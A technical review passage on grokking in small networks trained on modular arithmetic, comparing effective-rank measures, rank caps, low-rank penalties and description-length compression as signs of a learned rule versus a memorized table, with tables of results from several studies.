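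The last column below applies the same definitions to a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 103 of 0.05. This is roughly what one would expect from a network that has learned five frequencies and kept some leftover weights.

| Measure | Calculation | One value of 10, twenty of 1 | Ten values of 1, 103 of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | e^H, with shares from σ | 13.9 | 41.9 |
| Effective rank, squared first | e^H, with shares from σ² | 2.6 | 11.9 |
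| Stable rank | Σσ² / largest σ² | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.4 | 10.5 |

In the second matrix, the 103 weak directions hold 2.5% of the squared norm, but they raise the effective rank from 10 to 42 under the usual definition. They barely change the versions that square the singular values first. A measure should respond to weak directions if it is meant to detect the remains of a lookup table, but not if it is meant to count the directions of the main circuit.

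Published papers use several of these definitions. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* reports both effective rank and stable rank. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, use the Roy–Vetterli formula unchanged. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, cite the same formula but omit the exponential and divide the entropy by the matrix's rank, which gives 2.63/21, or 0.125, for the first matrix in the table. With this version, a matrix with 21 equal singular values scores 0.145 and one with 113 equal singular values scores 0.042, although both use every direction they have. The measure is suitable for following one matrix through training but not for comparing matrices of different sizes. In general, effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition on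 matrices of the same shape.

Multiplying a whole layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 changes the weight norm but not the effective rank, because all the singular values of each matrix scale by the same factor and their shares stay the same. Rescaling a single rectifier unit does change the shares. For example, if a layer has two units and its matrix has two singular values of 1, its effective rank is 2. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 makes the singular values 10 and 1 and lowers the effective rank to 1.36. As with the norm, long training with weight decay should remove most of this arbitrary difference.

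### Ten directions for five frequencies

The embedding matrix of a transformer gives each input symbol, or token, its own list of numbers. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, it has 113 columns, one for each number from 0 to 112, and each column has 128 entries. If the network uses the circle method at frequency k, the column for the number a contains

cos(2πka/113)·c + sin(2πka/113)·s

where c and s are two fixed vectors that are the same for every a. Each frequency therefore adds two directions to the matrix. The cosine alone would not be enough, since at k = 1 the numbers 30 and 83 have the same cosine, and only the sine tells them apart. With five frequencies, every column is a combination of the same ten vectors, so the matrix has a rank of at most 10. There are 56 different frequencies for modulus 113, and together with a constant term their sines and cosines fill all 113 dimensions.

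The trained network came close to this. Its embedding matrix had appreciable strength at six frequencies, or twelve directions, although later layers made real use of only five of those frequencies. The clearest case was the map from the middle layer's units to the scores for the 113 answers. Nanda and colleagues approximated it with ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the map's norm. But that map is the product of two weight matrices, and a product can have low rank even if its factors don't. Researchers usually measure the individual matrices, whose effective rank may stay well above 10.

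The circle doesn't help a network trained on shuffled answers. The answer for 8 + 50 carries no information about the answer for 9 + 50, so the network must be able to treat each of the 113 tokens separately. Spreading the tokens evenly over many directions keeps them apart with the smallest weights.

A table doesn't need many directions, though. The two-layer network in the 2016 proof that 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling projects every input onto one shared direction. For modular addition, this direction can compute 113a + b, which is different for each of the 12,769 pairs. Hidden units that switch on one after another as this number grows can then adjust the output to match each stored answer. The input matrix has rank 1, yet the network is purely a table. Its weight norm is large, because each output weight is the change in slope at a stored answer, typically around 80 for random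 answers from 0 to 112. The expectation that tables have high rank therefore depends on something, such as weight decay, that discourages tables with such large weights.

### Low rank and generalization in trained networks

Yunis and colleagues followed the singular values of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer during training on modular addition. They compared these runs:

| Share of pairs used in training | Weight decay | Generalization | Effective rank |
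|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | none within the training time | no low-rank solution |
| 30% | 1.0 | late and sudden | falls across all matrices as the test loss drops |
| 70% | none | gradual | falls |
| 90% | none | yes | low from early in training |

The 70% run used different settings, taken from earlier work on grokking without weight decay. In all four runs, the networks that generalized had the lower-rank weights.

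The run on 90% of the pairs is the most useful for comparing rank with the weight norm. Many of this network's singular values were above 1, and its largest exceeded the largest in the grokked network, where most of the other singular values were near zero. Its weight norm was therefore much higher, yet it too generalized with low-rank weights. The norm alone would have made this network look less like a rule than the grokked one. Yunis and colleagues conclude that strong weight decay removes the small singular values, which otherwise remain. But this network's test was easy even for a lookup table, because about nine in ten of the held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set.

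Yunis and colleagues point out that low rank in modular addition follows directly from the Fourier solution that Nanda and colleagues had found. Tasks without a known circuit are therefore more informative. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports that the weights of a 12-layer network trained to recognize handwritten digits also moved to low rank when the network grokked. It also matters when the rank is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) finds that the embedding matrix reaches its compressed value well after grokking begins.

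The random-label control is the closest thing to a direct test of effective rank. Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR10 twice, once with true labels and once with random ones, using the same constant learning rate. Both networks reached zero training error, but the middle layers had much higher effective rank with random labels than with true ones, where it was low. The results were similar for a larger image network and a speech-recognition network, although the speech network was too small to memorize all its random labels. This is good evidence that effective rank separates a network that has learned real structure from one that has only memorized a lookup table. It leaves open whether effective rank can order networks that have all learned from true labels, a task on which norm-based measures did badly.

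Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, measured a different quantity, the rank of a layer's activations (the outputs of its units on many examples). They counted the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that exceeded a small threshold. They trained networks with 400 units per layer to recognize handwritten digits, starting from large weights. In a 12-layer network trained on a small set, test accuracy began to rise when the rank of the activations began to fall. When networks of the same depth were trained on different amounts of data, their weight norms fell smoothly along nearly the same curve, although they generalized at different times. Their rank curves differed, and the changes in rank matched the changes in test accuracy. They therefore consider the rank of the activations a better indicator of generalization than the weight norm.

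With 7,000 training examples, test accuracy rose in two stages. The rank fell at the start of training, rose during the first stage and fell again during the second. So during the first stage, the network got better on unseen digits while its activations used more directions.

Lower rank also did not go with easier generalization when Fan and colleagues varied the depth. With 5,000 examples, activations had a rank below 300 in one layer of the 4-layer network, three layers of the 8-layer network and six layers of the 12-layer network, but the deeper networks generalized later. Citing earlier work on image classifiers, Fan and colleagues suggest that these low-rank layers may even hinder generalization.

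### Training lowers the rank anyway

Effective rank falls in most training runs, so a fall is not strong evidence that a network has replaced a table with a rule. Yunis and colleagues trained networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling, with settings mostly taken from earlier papers. The effective rank of nearly all the weight matrices decreased over training, though none of these networks switched suddenly from memorizing to generalizing. Yunis and colleagues saw broadly similar behaviour in Pythia, a published family of language models, in versions with up to 2.8 billion weights.

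Theory offers two reasons, both of which depend on depth. They are simplest to see in a linear network, which has no rectifiers, so its layers multiply into one matrix. If N layers contribute equally to each direction, a direction of total strength s has strength s^(1/N) in each layer. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to N·s^(2−2/N), so with two or more layers a strong direction grows faster than a weak one. The weight decay penalty on the direction is N·s^(2/N).

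The second column of the next table gives the strength of the weaker of two directions when the stronger reaches 1. The two start at strengths 0.02 and 0.01 and reduce the loss equally well. The last two columns give the weight-decay penalties for one direction of strength 2 and for two directions of strength 1 each.

| Layers | Weaker direction when the stronger reaches 1 | Penalty, one direction of strength 2 | Penalty, two directions of strength 1 |
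|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

With one layer, the two directions grow together, and weight decay favours spreading strength over both. With three or more layers, both gradient descent and weight decay concentrate strength in one direction. Neither calculation depends on whether the labels follow a rule.

This theory assumes that the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next, but Yunis and colleagues found no such alignment in real networks at the start of training and only weak, temporary alignment later. The effective rank still fell, so the mechanism in practical networks must differ at least in part. They guess that weight decay lowers the rank because the strongest directions do most to reduce the loss, so the penalty removes the weak ones first. When they raised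 weight decay from zero in steps, the effective rank fell further in every architecture, until the decay was strong enough to shrink all the weights toward zero.

A falling effective rank in a single run is therefore weak evidence. Like the weight norm, it needs a matching random-label control.

### Rules that use many directions

The number of directions a rule needs depends on the task and on how the network implements it. The modulo-23 network of He and colleagues uses the same method as the five-frequency transformer, but its 11 frequencies need 22 of the 23 possible directions. If the frequencies are about equally strong, the effective rank of its input weights is close to the maximum and about as high as that of a lookup table.

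Yunis expects language modelling to need many directions for a different reason. A language model may have to memorize how rare words behave, so a low-rank solution may not exist, whereas sorting images into ten classes may not require such memorization. He finds that lower rank very roughly goes with better generalization, until the rank becomes too low and performance collapses. Since nobody knows the minimum rank for most tasks, a high effective rank could mean memorization or a task with many parts.

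The clearest counterexample comes from modular arithmetic. Zhang, Chan and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, each with a weight norm of 30, that added modulo 67 with 100% accuracy on the 2,245 pairs outside the training set. They trained one with AdamW, a standard optimizer with weight decay, and found the other with a sampling method from physics that moves through possible weight settings and favours the kinds of solution that occupy the largest volume. The effective ranks below use the Roy–Vetterli formula, which has a maximum of 128 for each of these matrices.

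| Weight matrix | Trained with AdamW | Found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, queries | 2.2 | 96.8 |
| Attention, keys | 7.2 | 97.4 |
| Attention, values | 33.6 | 84.2 |
| Attention, output | 36.2 | 83.5 |
| Middle layer, input | 48.1 | 116.1 |
| Middle layer, output | 33.7 | 116.6 |

A square matrix of that size filled with independent random numbers would have an effective rank of about 103, so the sampled network's query and key matrices are close to random by this measure. The network still computes the right answer for every pair. The two networks also differ in training loss, which was about 0.37 for the sampled one and 0.14 for the other, but the gap in rank is far too large to read as a gap between a table and a rule. This suggests that much of the low rank in ordinary grokked networks comes from the training method.

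Zhang, Chan and colleagues also trained both networks further, on the original training pairs mixed with 500 new examples that had random answers. After both had memorized the new examples, the AdamW network's accuracy on the original test pairs had dropped to about 75%, while the sampled network, which had the higher rank, kept about 95%. The gap was smaller when the new examples followed a rule. With x² + y modulo 37, the AdamW network scored 84% and the sampled network 98%, and with x + y modulo 37 they scored 97% and nearly 100%. The researchers suggest that spreading the computation over many directions leaves spare capacity for new information, but they describe the evidence as correlational, and it comes from one starting network of each kind.

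The same experiment measured how effective rank changes when a network that already has a rule also memorizes a table. In the sampled network, the effective rank of all six matrices fell as the network memorized the 500 random answers, and the middle layer's input matrix dropped from 116 to 83. In the AdamW network, the middle layer's output matrix rose from 34 to 45, its input matrix fell from 48 to 41, and some attention matrices rose while others fell.

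## When rank falls, and whether the fall causes generalization

A network's effective rank keeps changing after the network has learned a rule, so the measured value depends on when in training one measures it. If a falling rank causes networks to generalize, the rank should fall before test accuracy rises, and forcing it down early should make networks generalize sooner. Two 2026 studies of modular arithmetic tested these predictions, one by following networks long after they had generalized and the other by limiting the rank from the start.

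### Reading the rank at the onset

The grokking onset is a convenient time to measure a network because the network then starts to answer unseen questions correctly. *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, by Truong Xuan Khanh, examines whether measurements taken at onset also describe the network at the end of training. Khanh trained two-layer feedforward networks on addition modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six seeds per setting. Each setting held the weight norm at a fixed multiple of the norm at which freely trained networks generalize. Khanh defined onset as reaching 90% test accuracy and computed the effective rank of the embedding matrix from its squared singular values.

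| Norm, relative to free training | Embedding rank at onset | Final embedding rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 46 | about 42 |
| 105% | about 48 | about 12 |

The two settings' ranks look the same at onset, but their final ranks differ by a factor of about 3.5. The final rank distinguishes the networks at 100%, which never generalized completely, with test accuracy levelling off near 99%.

In every setting that compressed, the rank at onset was 3 to 5 times the final rank. The gap also appeared under ordinary weight decay, without any control of the norm, where the median embedding rank fell from 37 at onset to 18 on addition and from 23 to 3 on parity. The participation ratio and the stable rank were also higher at onset than at the end, though by less. In a one-layer transformer, the rank at onset was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final rank, and only 16 of the 21 runs with a fixed norm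 generalized. Khanh doesn't claim that any published study reached a wrong conclusion this way. But a network measured at onset will look more like a lookup table than it does later, so comparing it with a fully trained control biases the result against finding a general rule.

### How long the embedding takes to compress

Khanh dates compression to the step at which the embedding's rank has completed 90% of its fall from its onset value to its final value. In the feedforward networks, this came a median of 18,000 steps after the onset for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalize. With a threshold of 80% instead of 90%, the lag for addition drops to 11,500 steps, and with 95% it rises to 24,750. In the transformer, the median lag was about 27,000 steps.

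Yunis and colleagues had reported that low-rank weights appear just as the loss on held-out data drops. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because rank can start falling with the loss and finish much later. The results of AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, are harder to reconcile with Khanh's. In their networks the rank of the embedding stayed largely stable, while the rank of the next layer fell early, levelled off and fell again as the network grokked. They used much weaker weight decay, and Khanh does not resolve the discrepancy.

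The lag also depends on the architecture. Khanh trained a transformer with and without layer normalization, changing nothing else, and calculated how much of the total fall in embedding rank the network had completed by the onset:

(starting rank − rank at onset) / (starting rank − final rank)

The share of the fall in rank completed by the onset of generalization was 0.87 without layer normalization and 0.25 with it. If a matrix started at rank 80 and ended at 20, a share of 0.87 would put its rank at onset at 28, and a share of 0.25 would put it at 65, more than three times the final value. The cause of this difference is unknown. Khanh tested whether it arises because layer normalization makes the network insensitive to the scale of its embedding. He fixed the criteria for accepting this explanation before the test, then added a normalization that removed only the scale. The share stayed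 high, at 0.90, so he rejected the explanation.

The rank measured at the end of training might still fall if training continued. In feedforward networks with weak weight decay, the embedding had a rank of about 22 at onset and stayed there for a while. Then the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. Someone who stopped training on the plateau would have reported 22 as the converged rank.

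This is one author's work, and nobody else has repeated it. The existence of a lag is well supported, because it recurred on two tasks and two architectures. The layer-normalization result comes from a few seeds trained for at most 60,000 steps, so its direction is more credible than its size. Khanh also reports that the relation between norm and final rank did not hold across settings. In feedforward networks with a fixed norm, a higher norm always gave a lower final rank. In the transformer, the final rank of the embedding hardly depended on the norm, and in freely trained feedforward networks a higher final norm was weakly associated with a higher final rank.

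### Rank follows accuracy and not memorization

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, by Mehendale and Chopra, tracks the middle layer of a one-layer transformer as it trains on addition modulo 97 with 30% of the pairs. With a weight decay of 1.0, 29 of 30 seeds reached the onset of generalization, defined here as 95% test accuracy, within 25,000 steps. All 29 had fitted their training data by step 250, but their onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. This wide range makes it possible to tell whether the fall in rank follows the fitting of the training data or the onset.

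Weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at every step, which leaves 2% of their random starting values after 4,000 steps. Random weights spread over all directions, so their decay lowers the effective rank of the middle layer's input matrix to about 60% of its starting value, whatever the network has learned. To exclude this drop, Mehendale and Chopra measured compression only from step 4,000. The rank then dropped again, most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two times. They trained half of the seeds only after settling on this measure, and those seeds gave nearly the same lag, 850 steps.

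The drop in rank began before its steepest point, though. It started about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 34%, and 37% of the drop came before the onset. In 28 of the 29 seeds, it started after accuracy had first reached 10%. So the fall in rank overlaps with the rise in accuracy, and whether it "follows" generalization depends partly on the 95% threshold. The 900-step figure doesn't contradict Khanh's 27,000 either, since he measured when the embedding had nearly finished compressing, and these runs ended at step 25,000.

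Seven transformers memorized the training set but did not generalize in the time allowed. After step 4,000 their effective rank fell by 15–23%, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which by itself keeps the rank higher, so the cleanest comparison is between the networks that grokked and the one failed seed with the same weight decay. The next table compares the networks by a cruder measure, the number of directions that hold 99% of the squared norm of the middle layer's input matrix.

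| Step | Seeds that had not yet reached their onset | Seeds past their onset | Seed that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 | 43 | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 | 32 | 86 |
| 15,000 | 67 | 22 | 81 |

At step 5,000, before any seed had generalized, the 29 successful seeds averaged 73.5 directions and the failed one had 75. Their ranks at that point did not indicate which would succeed.

Rank was even less informative in a feedforward network that Mehendale and Chopra trained on the same task. The network had 128 hidden units, and its loss was the squared distance from fixed targets. The effective rank of its input matrix was about 116 at the onset, near step 12,600. It began to fall only around step 19,000 and reached 104 at step 100,000. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, ended at about 114, a difference of about 10 directions out of 128.

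Much of this late fall came from the optimizer. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a tiny constant, ε. Late in training the gradients are so small that ε makes up most of the divisor, so a smaller ε means larger steps. Mehendale and Chopra continued training three generalizing networks from step 20,000 with different values of ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ the final effective rank was 117.8, and with ε = 10⁻⁹ it was 94.7. Every network kept 100% test accuracy. A setting that most papers leave at its default can therefore change effective rank by about 23.

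### Counting directions by accuracy or by outputs

Effective rank summarizes a weight matrix's singular values but doesn't measure whether the network uses them. A more direct method is to keep the k strongest directions of the matrix, delete the rest, and find the smallest k at which the network retains enough of its test accuracy, usually 99%.

That criterion can mislead because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. Suppose deleting a set of weak directions shifts the margin by 0.2. If the margin was 0.1, the network may now give the wrong answer, but if it was 0.47, the network still gives the right one. The deleted directions contributed equally to the scores in both cases, but under the accuracy criterion they count as necessary only in the first.

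This happened in the feedforward network. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, its median margin grew from 0.105 to 0.470, and the number of directions required for accuracy fell from about 110 to 65. Mehendale and Chopra then counted the directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values. This number didn't fall. It was about 122 before the onset and at step 20,000, and 127 at the end of training. The accuracy count meanwhile rose again to 89, so the answer it gives also depends on the step at which it is measured.

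The output count stays so high because of the targets. Each target is a list of 97 entries with a one at the right answer and zeros elsewhere, which contains all 48 frequencies in equal strength. Leaving out one frequency (a sine and a cosine) removes 2/97 of the squared size of the outputs, which changes them by √(2/97), or 14%, more than the 10% allowed. A network that matches these targets therefore has to include nearly every frequency, even though a few would be enough to pick the right answer. By this count the rule scores no lower than a table, since a network trained on random labels needed 123 directions.

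The transformer behaved differently. Its loss rewards a high probability for the right answer and doesn't fix the scores of the other answers. The table shows how many directions keep its outputs within 10%, across the embedding, the output matrix and the two middle-layer matrices.

| Time | Directions per matrix |
|---|---|
| 3,000 steps before the onset (16% test accuracy) | 27–53 |
| At the onset | 11–17 |
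| End of training | 8–13 |

The embedding used about four frequencies. Each takes two directions, which predicts a count of about eight, close to the final count. For the two middle-layer matrices and the output matrix, the count was halfway down 740 to 960 steps before the onset. According to a test that Nanda and colleagues devised, the network was removing its memorizing components at about the same time. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization. Transformers that never grokked kept two to nine times as many directions, so in this architecture the output matrix's count separates the two solutions.

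The difference in loss explains only part of the difference between the architectures. When the feedforward network used the transformer's type of loss, its output count was still about 120 just after the onset and fell to between 70 and 81 only at the end of training.

### Forcing the rank down early

The timing of the fall in rank can't show whether low rank causes generalization, so Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank directly. They replaced a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W can't exceed r. If low rank causes grokking, capping the rank at a value still high enough to represent the solution should make grokking start earlier.

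Splitting a matrix into two factors changes training even without a rank cap. As in any two-layer linear network, the weight decay penalty on a direction of strength s becomes 2s instead of s². The total penalty is then proportional to the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm, and this pushes weak directions toward zero. The effect of a cap should therefore be measured against a factorized matrix with no cap. In the feedforward network, factorizing at full rank moved the onset from about step 12,500 to step 1,670. With a cap of 32, the onset came at step 4,130, about three times earlier than in the ordinary network but two and a half times later than in the factorized network with no cap.

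The transformer results, with five seeds for each setting and a limit of 25,000 steps, were:

| Matrix | Cap on rank | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None factorized | none | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Middle layer, input | none (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Middle layer, input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Middle layer, input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Middle layer, input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
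| Middle layer, input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | none (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions in the middle layer's input matrix and 8 in the embedding. Rank caps of 16 or more allow this solution, but none clearly sped up grokking, and capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

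The evidence against a speed-up is good, but the 15 failures are harder to interpret. The embedding control took 18,050 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,900, so a modest delay would push many runs past the 25,000-step limit. As with the runs at a high fixed norm, some of the failed runs may have generalized if trained for longer. The means also leave out the failed runs, which makes the capped networks look faster than they were. A cap of 32 did worse than a cap of 24, which suggests a lot of noise between seeds.

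The nuclear-norm penalty also pushes the control toward low rank, and the control's factorized matrix ended with an effective rank of 8 to 12, the same as in the capped networks. The experiment therefore shows that a hard limit adds nothing useful to a soft penalty that already produces a low-rank matrix. It is weaker evidence about whether the soft penalty itself helps.

Mehendale and Chopra tested this only in the feedforward network, by adding a nuclear-norm penalty to the input matrix. A penalty of 10⁻⁷ lowered the effective rank at step 11,500 from 116 to 78.5 and delayed the onset of generalization from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A penalty three times as large stopped the network from learning. Early compression clearly slowed generalization here, but this network's solution uses nearly all its directions.

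### Blocking the fall

A cap tests whether an early fall in rank brings generalization forward, while the opposite experiment prevents the fall and checks whether generalization is delayed. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports the second kind of experiment, on the activations just before a transformer's output layer. Khanh is also the first author of this paper, so the study isn't independent of his audit. The measure is the entropy of the activations' spread over directions, divided by its maximum, so 1 means an even spread. In a layer of width 128, the paper's threshold of 0.609 would correspond to an effective rank of about 19.

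In all ten seeds the entropy fell below the threshold before test accuracy reached 99%, by an average of 1,020 steps. This seems to reverse the order found in the weights, but accuracy reaches 99% only near the end of its rise, and Mehendale and Chopra's output counts were also falling while accuracy rose. When Truong and colleagues mixed the activations during training to keep the entropy high, grokking came about 5,020 steps later, a barely significant delay (p = 0.044). With the weight norm matched to ordinary training, the delay was 8,304 steps and the evidence was much stronger.

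This suggests that the transformer needs to concentrate its activations to generalize, unless the mixing disturbed the rule in some other way. The rank-cap results are compatible with this, since concentration can be necessary without being enough. In feedforward networks, entropy fell but grokking did not follow, so low entropy does not show that a network has learned a rule.

### A soft penalty that seemed to help

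*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports a benefit from lowering the rank in a two-layer transformer. The network normalizes its queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which inputs to combine, so multiplying the matrices that produce them by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary weight decay only rescales a matrix, so once the network has fitted its data and the gradients vanish, it can't simplify what these matrices compute. Li's low-rank decay subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Starting from singular values of 10 and 1, ordinary decay of 10% gives 9 and 0.9, which for a normalized layer is the same function. Subtracting 0.5 twice gives 9 and 0, which removes a direction and so lowers the rank.

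When trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, the network with low-rank decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the one with ordinary decay was still below 50%. In the first 500 steps, the stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 with low-rank decay, and to about 25 with ordinary decay. Low-rank decay also worked over a wider range of training fractions and decay strengths.

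Li calls the work a preliminary draft that lacks results over several seeds and doesn't establish that the fall in rank caused generalization. The choice of matrices also matters. The query matrix had rank 4 in every one-layer transformer that Mehendale and Chopra studied, including the seven that never generalized, because each of the four attention heads used only one query. A low rank in such a matrix therefore doesn't show whether the network has learned a rule, though Li's two-layer network may differ.

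Low-rank penalties have the best chance of working where the answer itself has low rank. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) studies matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. With weak weight decay on two factors, the model first fits the known entries with a poor, high-norm solution. It then drifts until all but three singular values decay and the result matches the true matrix. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with a low-rank penalty, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They find that a shallow model needs such a penalty to reach a low-rank solution. Even with the penalty, when data is scarce, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm can have a higher rank than necessary. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row and 2 in the lower left. Only a 4 in the last place gives rank 1, with a nuclear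 norm of 5. Filling in a 1 lowers the norm to 4 but gives rank 2.

Li's result and the rank caps don't contradict each other, because they compare different things. In Li's baseline network, ordinary weight decay has little direct effect on the rank of the attention matrices. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer had no normalization, and ordinary weight decay was enough to make it grok. Li also left the embedding alone, where a cap did the most harm, and a penalty, unlike a cap, lets the network keep or regrow a direction. The difference between soft and hard limits can't be the whole explanation, since the soft penalty on the feedforward network delayed grokking.

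If generalization began sooner under low-rank decay, that would also not show that low rank caused it. The penalty keeps changing the weights after ordinary weight decay has stopped affecting the function, and that continued movement might let the network leave its lookup solution. Applying Li's penalty to a transformer without normalization, over several seeds, would show whether the benefit remains when ordinary weight decay already works.

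## Description length: compressing a trained network

Effective rank counts the directions a weight matrix uses, but it doesn't measure how precisely the weights along them must be set. Description length measures both, in bits. It can also be compared with the size of a lookup table, which is 26,100 bits for the training answers at modulus 113. A network that compresses to far less than that cannot be storing arbitrary answers one by one.

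### The shortest program

Description length builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million ones has low Kolmogorov complexity because one line of code can print it, and printing a billion ones takes only a few more digits in that line. Most strings can barely be compressed. Fewer than 2^(N−10) programs are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 N-bit strings can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

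No program can compute this length for every string. Suppose one could, and that it was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But that program would itself be little more than 10,000 bits long, which is a contradiction. Running every short program to see what it prints doesn't work either, because some never stop and no general method identifies which.

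The compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original, so their combined length is an upper limit on the original's Kolmogorov complexity. The decompressor is the same for every network, so its length doesn't affect comparisons. A small file shows that the original is simple, but a large file may mean only that the compressor missed a pattern.

Compressors miss some patterns in a network's weights, which helps when using them to distinguish a memorized table from a general rule. The starting weights and the choice of training pairs usually come from a random-number generator with a short seed, and training is a fixed procedure. On hardware with repeatable arithmetic, a short script containing the seed, the formula for the answers and the number of training steps would reproduce the trained weights exactly. If a network memorizes modular addition and later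 groks it, the scripts for the two stages differ only in the number of steps, so the network has low Kolmogorov complexity at both stages. A useful measure therefore needs a description language too weak to rerun the training.

Weaker languages also make description length computable. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) explain in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length* that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because its language can express any program. The minimum description length principle replaces that language with a less powerful one.

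### Bits for the model, bits for the data

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978 (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). Its oldest form is the two-part code, in which one part describes a model and the other describes the data using that model. The best model is the one that minimizes the combined length of the two parts.

An ideal code spends −log2(q) bits on an outcome to which the model gives probability q. A right answer with a probability of 1/113 costs 6.82 bits, and one with a probability of 99% costs 0.014 bits. The bits for the data are therefore the training loss in another unit, summed over the examples. For the 3,830 training pairs at modulus 113, the totals are:

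| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, all answers equally likely | 0 | 26,100 | 26,100 |
| Table of half the answers | 13,050 | 13,050 | 26,100 |
| Table of all the answers | 26,100 | 0 | 26,100 |
| The rule as a short program | a few hundred | 0 | a few hundred |

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a lookup table doesn't shorten the total description, because it only moves bits from the data to the model. A general rule saves nearly all of those bits.

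The length of the model part of a network's code depends on how precisely the weights are written. As Grünwald and Roos explain, a two-part code allows only a discrete grid of values and gives each value a share w of a total of 1, so that encoding the value takes −log2(w) bits. In a simple statistical model, n examples determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so a finer grid wastes bits, and each parameter needs about ½ log2(n) bits. With 3,830 examples, that is about 6 bits instead of the usual 32. This still overestimates the code length for neural networks, because many of their weights can change without affecting the output. Singular learning theory replaces half the number of parameters, which multiplies log2(n) in the total, with the local learning coefficient.

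### Compression with a tolerance

Most of the information in a trained network's weights is noise from the random start and the training procedure. Noise is incompressible, so it dominates the size of an ordinary compressed file. There is also no general procedure for removing it, because no program can decide whether a string is random. DeMoss and colleagues let the loss decide which details matter, much as the JPEG image format discards details that the eye hardly notices. Their procedure has five steps:

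1. Compute the singular values of each weight matrix and divide them by their sum. Keep the strongest directions until their shares add up to a threshold τ, and delete the rest.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
3. Compute the loss of the simplified network on the training data. If it differs from the original loss by the tolerance ε or more, reject this simplification.
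4. Otherwise, compress the simplified weights with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and record the size.
5. Choose new values of τ and Δ with a search method that learns from earlier attempts, and repeat. The smallest accepted file is the estimate.

The truncation saves space only if few directions remain. Storing k directions of a matrix with m rows and n columns takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. Suppose a 113 × 128 embedding matrix has ten singular values of 1 and 103 of 0.05. With τ = 0.66, the procedure keeps ten directions and stores 2,410 numbers instead of 14,464. With τ = 0.9, it would need 83 directions and about 20,000 numbers, so it stores the full matrix instead.

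In their main experiments, DeMoss and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 1. With the usual loss, averaged over examples and based on natural logarithms, this lets compression raise the loss of a network that fits its data perfectly by up to 1.44 bits per example, about a fifth of the bits needed to store an answer. A network at that limit gives the right answer a typical probability of 37%. This tolerance is generous, but looser and tighter ones changed only the size of the estimates, not their pattern over training.

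### Rise and fall on four tasks

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds per task. They trained on 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division. When they used their own regularizer, the networks' compressed size rose during memorization, peaked, and fell as the networks generalized. Without any regularization, the compressed size also rose during memorization but tended to stay high, and the networks never generalized.

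This matches the two-part code's prediction, but the comparison is less clean than a random-label control. The unregularized networks differ from the others in both how they were trained and what they learned, and regularization shrinks the description of almost any network.

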